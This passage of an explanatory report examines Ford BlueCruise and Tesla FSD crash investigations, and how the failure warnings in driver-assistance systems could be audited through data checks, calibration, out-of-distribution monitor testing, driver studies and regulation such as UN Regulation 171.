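Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, also failed to act, which the same design does not explain. The NTSB says both situations involved a stationary vehicle ahead, high speed and darkness, and were likely beyond what Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle at the time. NHTSA adds that poor lighting can limit the sensors. Perception problems may therefore have contributed, but the speed limit in the software was enough to prevent cruise control from braking.

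NHTSA collected 32 crash reports and 2,004 reports of other incidents involving BlueCruise and similar Ford systems, which are on about 2.5 million vehicles. A recurring complaint was that cruise control did not slow for a stopped or slow vehicle and the driver had to brake hard. Owners often described the lack of braking as unexpected. NHTSA had not confirmed the cause of every complaint, but together they suggest that many drivers did not know, or had forgotten, that the system might not brake in these situations.

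In principle, warning about a designed limit is easy, because a car can use its speedometer to detect when it has passed 62 mph. But hands-free BlueCruise works only on certain roads, and much motorway driving is above that speed. A symbol meaning "will not brake for stationary vehicles" would be on for most of a motorway journey, and drivers would soon stop noticing it. Changing the limit, or disabling hands-free driving above it, would address the hazard more directly. Tesla's problem is harder to solve with a rule, because its cars must first detect that the view has become too poor.

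### Attention reminders that did not help

BlueCruise has a camera that watches the driver, but the NTSB found that a brief look at the road could reset its distraction timer. If a car gives an alert after 5 seconds of looking away, a driver who alternates between looking at a screen for 4 seconds and at the road for half a second would spend 89% of the time looking away without getting an alert. The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away from the road, with only short glances back, and the NTSB concluded that the car's entertainment system had distracted the driver.

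In the Philadelphia crash, the camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of the road. The driver was probably using a phone and had also been drinking, which the NTSB names as a cause of the driver's failure to respond.

The board found that relying too much on automation contributed to both crashes, but the Philadelphia crash alone is weak evidence of overtrust because alcohol, speeding and phone use could each have delayed the driver's response. The San Antonio crash is clearer evidence because the driver impaired by alcohol was in the stationary car.

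A Ford spokesperson stressed in a CNN report, carried by KTVZ, that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the criticism, because Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore a stationary car when travelling at 120 km/h. In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford for more information on four frontal collisions, two of them fatal (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or obtained a recall by early December 2026.

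### Tesla's confidential answers

Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. On 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about alert thresholds, false alarms and the individual crashes, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Answers about timing, training data and the yellow alert were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public version of Tesla's answers and no recall over this defect.

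One of the delayed answers concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of relying on cameras alone, and Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects it to the decision to remove radar. Without the text, it is unclear whether the document records a warning from engineers, a test result or something else.

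The public may never see most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its first reply secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that others could use them to smear its brand. Tesla made the same request in December 2025 for data on 22 incidents, and again in March 2026 for data on eight. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that another reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

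NHTSA can read the confidential answers and act on them, but outside researchers cannot use them to check whether FSD was confident and wrong, which is the main question here. FSD's confidence in the road ahead may have stayed high in the fog, or it may have fallen without triggering an alert. The driver could not have told the difference. The two investigations therefore show that drivers can lack a warning when they need one, but neither has publicly established that an unfamiliar input caused misplaced confidence.

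### Why nine crashes give no rate

Calculating a crash rate for FSD in poor visibility requires the distance driven with it in glare, fog or dust. Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million cars would be meaningless, because owners use FSD to very different extents and mostly in good visibility. Nine crashes in 10 million miles of poor visibility would be 0.9 per million miles, but over a billion miles the rate would be a hundred times lower. NHTSA has requested mileage by month and driving mode, but not by visibility. Even with the right distance, the rate would be very uncertain, because a count of nine is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 4 to 17. The rate would also have to be compared with that of people driving unassisted in the same conditions.

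It is also impossible to tell from the crashes how often the warning works, because there is no crash to investigate when FSD detects fog and the driver takes over in time. Nine investigated crashes could come from a detector that misses nine dangerous situations out of ten or from one that misses nine out of 10,000.

The count is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla during the investigation, not from the crash-reporting scheme or the press. The most severe crashes may be the easiest to miss because, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no automatic data if a crash destroys the car's communication system. Ford's cars had a related gap, since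 the data they transmitted did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off.

NHTSA has also changed its definition of a relevant crash. In 2024 it asked about crashes in which FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began, but in 2026 it shortened this window to 15 seconds. A crash that began 20 seconds after the driver took control from FSD would count only under the 2024 definition.

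More crashes keep emerging, although their relevance is often unclear. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's two systems was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

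## How can these failures be audited before and after release?

Crash reports can't show how often a warning works, so an audit has to begin before release. Auditors examine, in order, the conditions the system has to cover, the training data, the model's calibration, the runtime monitor, the driver's understanding of the warning, and the cars on the road. The maker holds most of the evidence, and each step can produce a reassuring result while missing important failures.

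### The argument an audit has to test

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how detecting unfamiliar inputs can support such an argument. The paper is about autonomous systems, but a similar argument applies to driver assistance, where the driver is the fallback.

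A safety case makes claims only about the ODD, but detecting when the car leaves the ODD is not enough, because the model can also fail inside it. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training images. The training settings the developers chose may also keep the model from learning a sign that was in the data. A monitor that compares images with the training data could flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but might well accept the sign the model failed to learn.

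For lane keeping in fog, the safety case could rest on three claims: the model usually finds the lane, the monitor detects when it doesn't, and the driver then takes over in time. Suppose that on 1,000 foggy stretches of road the model loses the lane 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of these failures. Drivers respond in time to 90% of the warnings and notice half of the unannounced failures. That leaves 18 uncorrected failures, 8 with a warning and 10 without. In this example, halving the model's failures would help slightly more than a perfect monitor, leaving 9 uncorrected failures instead of 10.

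The monitor's detection rate must be measured on stretches where the model failed. A monitor could flag 950 of the 1,000 foggy stretches and still miss half of the 100 where the model failed. Hodge and colleagues also criticise papers that treat "familiar" as "safe", and stress that a 99% accurate detector does not by itself make a system safe.

### Listing the conditions and checking the data

An audit starts with a list of the conditions it covers, with measurable limits. "Fog" is too vague, but a tester can use "visibility of 50 to 100 metres, at night, on worn markings" to decide where and when to drive. The manufacturer writes this list and, under UNECE Regulation 171, must declare the system's boundaries to the authority that approves the car for sale.

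A short list can mislead, because a maker may declare fog outside the design while the system keeps steering in it. The regulation partly guards against this by requiring the maker to describe, and where reasonable demonstrate, what happens if the system stays active beyond its boundaries.

The list also has to include combinations of conditions, because a system that handles fog by day and clear nights may still fail in fog at night. Five kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four states of lane marking give 60 combinations.

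The second step is to check that the training data include each combination. Hodge and colleagues say the data should be complete (covering the intended ODD), relevant (containing nothing from outside it), accurate (free of distortions from collection and processing) and balanced (in suitable proportions). This check requires a count of the training examples for each combination, which usually only the maker and its suppliers have.

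Auditors should count separate recordings, because 50,000 foggy images may all come from the same eight mornings. Artificial images can also inflate the count. Hodge and colleagues point out that developers who generate images to fill a gap start from the data that had the gap, so the new images may repeat its biases. Even a high count of real recordings shows only that the model had the chance to learn from them.

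### Why each condition needs about 300 episodes

Testing the model and its monitor requires enough independent episodes. Here an episode is one occasion on which the model fails and the car should warn the driver. If the monitor misses a share p of such episodes, the chance that it misses none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small p,

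p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If testers run 300 episodes without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of episodes, so showing a rate below 1% then takes about 470 episodes in total. Running 300 episodes without a miss for each of the 60 combinations takes 18,000 episodes.

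A monitor needs a miss rate well below 1% to reliably pass a test of 300 episodes without a miss. One that misses 0.5% of episodes has a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. Failing the test therefore does not show that the miss rate is above 1%.

Finding 300 episodes can also take a lot of driving. If the model fails on one foggy stretch in ten, testers need to drive about 3,000 foggy stretches.

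It is tempting to count video frames instead. At 20 frames a second, ten fog banks that each last a minute provide 12,000 frames, and 3/12,000 would suggest a miss rate below 0.025%. But neighbouring frames show almost the same fog and road through the same lens. If the monitor recognises the fog in one frame, it will almost certainly do so in the next. Ten independent fog banks without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number.)

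A standard correction estimates how many independent frames the recordings are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each episode, and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on two frames from the same episode. With ρ = 0.9, the 12,000 frames are worth about 11 independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.5, they are worth only 20.

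Whole episodes can also resemble each other. If one car meets 300 fog banks on the same motorway in one winter, the result is weak evidence of how the system performs on other roads or with other cameras. Testers therefore need to spread the episodes over many places, days and cars.

### Calibration, one condition at a time

The third step is to measure calibration separately for each condition. This requires labelled outputs with their confidence scores, and outsiders rarely have access to the scores. With 300 independent outputs and 90% accuracy, the margin of error on the accuracy is about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal severe overconfidence but not slight overconfidence.

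Small samples also make the expected calibration error too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 20 outputs in each bin, all with 90% confidence. By chance, 17 may be correct in one bin and 19 in another, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 5 percentage points. Rare conditions have the smallest samples, so a model can look badly calibrated in them even when it is not. An auditor can allow for this by calculating the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show with the same number of outputs.

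Because calibration figures leave out whatever the model misses, the auditor also needs the share of missed objects or lane lines in each condition.

### Testing the monitor on conditions it has never met

In the fourth step, testers try the monitor on conditions that the developers held back when they trained it, trained the driving model and chose the threshold. For example, developers could train both systems on rain and snow but not on sleet. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target in advance, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also want independent testers to verify the model before release.

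The maker normally has to run this test, because only it can retrain the system without sleet in the training data. An outside body could choose the withheld condition and keep the test recordings secret until training is over.

The result can still overstate how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs. Many detectors now start from large models trained on pictures from across the internet, and Hodge and colleagues warn that those pictures may already include the supposedly unfamiliar inputs. The choice of test pictures matters too, because a kitchen is much easier to flag than a street in sleet. Testers also can only withhold conditions they have thought of.

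The test evaluates the method of building the monitor rather than the version drivers receive, because a sensible maker will put the sleet back into the training data before release. The released version needs its own tests on ordinary sleet.

The evidence should also include how long a detector takes to run. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report this, and that even fewer consider the worst case. A detector that usually responds in a twentieth of a second may sometimes take two seconds, which delays the warning.

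### Do drivers understand the warning?

The fifth step tests ordinary drivers who do not know when the system will fail. Testers need to record what the drivers do, because someone who can explain a symbol in a questionnaire may not notice it on the road. Makers have their own user studies, but outside researchers can run this test with little more than a car and a track, or a simulator.

Each driver can be tested with only one unexpected failure, because the first makes the driver alert to the next. If all 50 drivers in a test respond in time, the share of drivers who would not could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that this share is below 1% takes about 300 drivers, all responding in time, which is several times as many as took part in the experiments described earlier.

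Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to give the approval authority evidence that the system's driver monitoring and warning strategy is effective. It also requires free, plain-language information about the system's limits. But the regulation's introduction states that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand this information.

### Watching the fleet

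After release, the sixth step is to measure how often the car fails to warn in ordinary use. This requires counting how often a warning was needed and how often one appeared. Only the maker can collect both counts on a large scale.

Regulation 171 requires a yearly report that includes the distance driven with the system active, the serious crashes the maker knows of, and the number of times the system switched itself off because it had exceeded a boundary. The number of deactivations can mislead readers who don't know how often the system should have switched off. Suppose two models each meet 1,000 fog banks in which they should switch off. One detects 900 and the other 100, so their makers report 900 and 100 deactivations. The second system looks more dependable because it has fewer deactivations, although it missed 900 fog banks.

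If a car saves clips only after hard braking or a takeover, the clips leave out failures that nobody noticed. A maker could find these failures by saving short clips at random moments and having people label whether the car should have warned the driver. Where labels are missing, a statistical method such as CANDID-LKA can help, but it cannot detect errors that both cameras share.

After a software update, 300 successful episodes with the old version may not be evidence of how the new one will perform. Regulation 171 requires the yearly report to distinguish between versions if the maker changed the system significantly.

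Regulators also collect reports of individual crashes. In the United States, the rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The table compares them with the UN rules for Level 2 systems.

| | UN Regulation 171 | US order |
|---|---|---|
| When the system was on | At the crash or within 5 seconds before it | At the crash or within 30 seconds before it |
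| Crashes covered | Injury requiring medical assistance, or deployment of airbags or similar protection | Death, transport to hospital, collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or airbag deployment |
| Deadline | As soon as practical | Five days after the company learns of the crash |
| Regular report of distance driven | Yearly | None |

Only the US order requires a report if a driver takes over from the system 10 seconds before a crash. But the US reports don't include the distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. The order also excludes systems that only warn the driver and, for Level 2 cars, crashes whose only listed consequence is that a vehicle needs towing.

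Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need all three to judge whether an unfamiliar scene had caused the crash. NHTSA also says that in older reports companies sometimes recorded a Level 2 system as a more highly automated one, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct this.

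The text of the order sets a term of three years from its issue, which NHTSA dates to 24 April 2025, so reporting should continue until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gave the expiry date as April 2026 and described plans to make the order permanent. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the 2025 version kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some reporting duties.

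Approval authorities working under UN rules now have guidance for exchanging incident information through a common database. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records the guidance's adoption by 41 votes to none.

### Is there a number that a system has to meet?

None of the ISO standards, UN and US rules or consumer ratings discussed here sets a maximum calibration error or a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar inputs. They mostly require makers to follow a process, report crashes or keep the driver attentive.

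ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as when a model fails to recognise an overturned lorry. Developers have to identify the scenes that trigger such failures, search for unknown ones, and consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone. They then have to show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they set themselves.

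ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to AI in vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, the quality of its data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. It comes closest to the audit described here, but the developer again chooses the figures. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Regulation 171 is binding where countries apply it. The approval authority must examine situations in which "a system free from faults may create safety critical risks", a concern ISO 21448 shares. When the system detects that it has exceeded a boundary, it must go into stand-by and notify the driver immediately. If it detects a boundary ahead, it must tell the driver early enough to respond. But the regulation does not specify what share of boundaries the system has to detect.

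The regulation does set one performance figure. A system has a declared capability, such as avoiding a stationary car up to a certain speed, if it succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The maker must document this, but the regulation does not set a required number of tests. Showing a success rate above 90% with 95% confidence would take 29 independent tests with no failures.

The authority's own basic test requires far fewer. It runs each test at least twice and, if one run fails, repeats it once. Two successful runs are enough. If the system succeeds with probability q, its chance of passing is

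q² + 2q²(1 − q) = q²(3 − 2q).

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, but one that succeeds only 70% of the time still has a 78% chance. The authority may order more runs and must also vary the conditions, for example by turning the stationary car or changing its type. These tests check whether the tested car avoids a collision, not whether its confidence was justified.

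Changes to the regulation in 2026 mainly expanded what the systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of amendments on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. According to ETSC, the amendments allow these manoeuvres on all types of road, including city streets, if the driver's hands are on the wheel.

According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's delegate and others asked whether anyone had evaluated safety before extending the rules. The head of the task force replied that each phase added new uses and was not intended to correct safety deficiencies in earlier versions. The working party's chair expected the regulation to improve safety and said that safety data from all delegations would be welcome. This suggests that the working party had little fleet evidence to consult.

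Other proposals address unfamiliar inputs more directly. A proposal from April 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify how systems detect their boundaries, add safety management during operation, and address the repeatability of tests on algorithms that do not follow fixed rules. Repeatability matters because a trained model may respond differently to two images that look the same to a person, and no two runs on a test track produce identical images. A follow-up from May, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would clarify that a system must leave active mode when it detects that it is beyond a boundary, except while responding to an unavailable driver.

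China has gone further by issuing a mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance, its term for systems that both steer and control speed (People's Daily Online, *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. The announcement describes it as a set of safety requirements, so it is unclear whether any of them sets a figure for calibration or for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

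Consumer ratings test cars from the outside. In 2020, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, introduced assisted-driving gradings that cover how well the car assists, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and how it responds in an emergency. The lower of the first two scores counts, so strong assistance cannot make up for weak driver engagement. This discourages makers from building a capable system that invites overtrust, but it does not show whether the system can detect its own errors.

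The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US began rating partial automation systems in March 2024. The ratings assess safeguards such as driver monitoring, attention reminders and how the system responds when a driver ignores the reminders. Of the first 14 systems rated, 11 received the lowest rating, "poor". The ratings deliberately leave out how well the cameras and radar detect obstacles, so a car could get the top rating and still give no warning in fog.

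A numerical limit would have to be specific to be useful, because a maker could meet a single limit on average calibration error with good results on clear roads. A maximum rate of missed unfamiliar inputs for each driving condition would be harder to evade. Hodge and colleagues call for a standard on metrics and argue that, for safety, a low miss rate matters more than a high AUROC. They add that too many false alarms would make people distrust the system, so false alarms would need a limit too.

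### Access to the maker's data or tests from outside?

The argument for giving outside auditors access to internal data is that most of the evidence exists nowhere else. An outsider with a test car cannot count how many training images show sleet, see how confident the system was while its icon stayed steady, or collect 18,000 episodes. Internal data can also show which step failed when a car gave no warning.

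Regulation 171 gives this access to authorities but not to the public. The maker submits a formal set of documents but keeps the detailed analysis of hazards and faults, which the authority may inspect, for example at the maker's premises. The maker must keep this material for ten years after production of the vehicle ends. In the United States, where makers certify their own cars, NHTSA can demand data after problems emerge, as it did from Tesla in July 2026.

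Even auditors with access to the maker's records and tests depend on the maker's choices about what to record, how to label it and which tests to run. Under Regulation 171, the authority normally follows the maker's test procedures when it checks the system's functions, unless the regulation prescribes its own. An inspector who sees only the maker's tests may miss a condition that the maker overlooked.

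Outside testing avoids this problem. The testers choose the conditions, examine the car that customers buy and can publish everything. They also observe whether a warning appears in time for the driver to act. But they can test only a few cars in a few places, and an update may make their results out of date.

Outside testers are better placed to find failures, while makers are better placed to measure how common they are. If a maker claims that its system always detects fog, testers can disprove the claim without internal data by finding one failure they can reproduce on a track. Showing that failures are rare takes hundreds of episodes in each condition, which in practice means using the maker's fleet.

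An auditor could combine the two by recording several hundred difficult episodes, keeping them secret and running them through the production software under supervision. The maker would disclose the software's confidence, the monitor's score and any warning for each episode, but not the maker's code or training data. The auditor could repeat the test after every update, replacing some recordings each time so that the maker could not tune the system to the test.

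The recordings would have to come from the maker's cameras in their normal position, because pictures from another camera could be unfamiliar for that reason alone. Replaying them also wouldn't show how the car's steering errors change what the camera records next, so some episodes would still need a test track.
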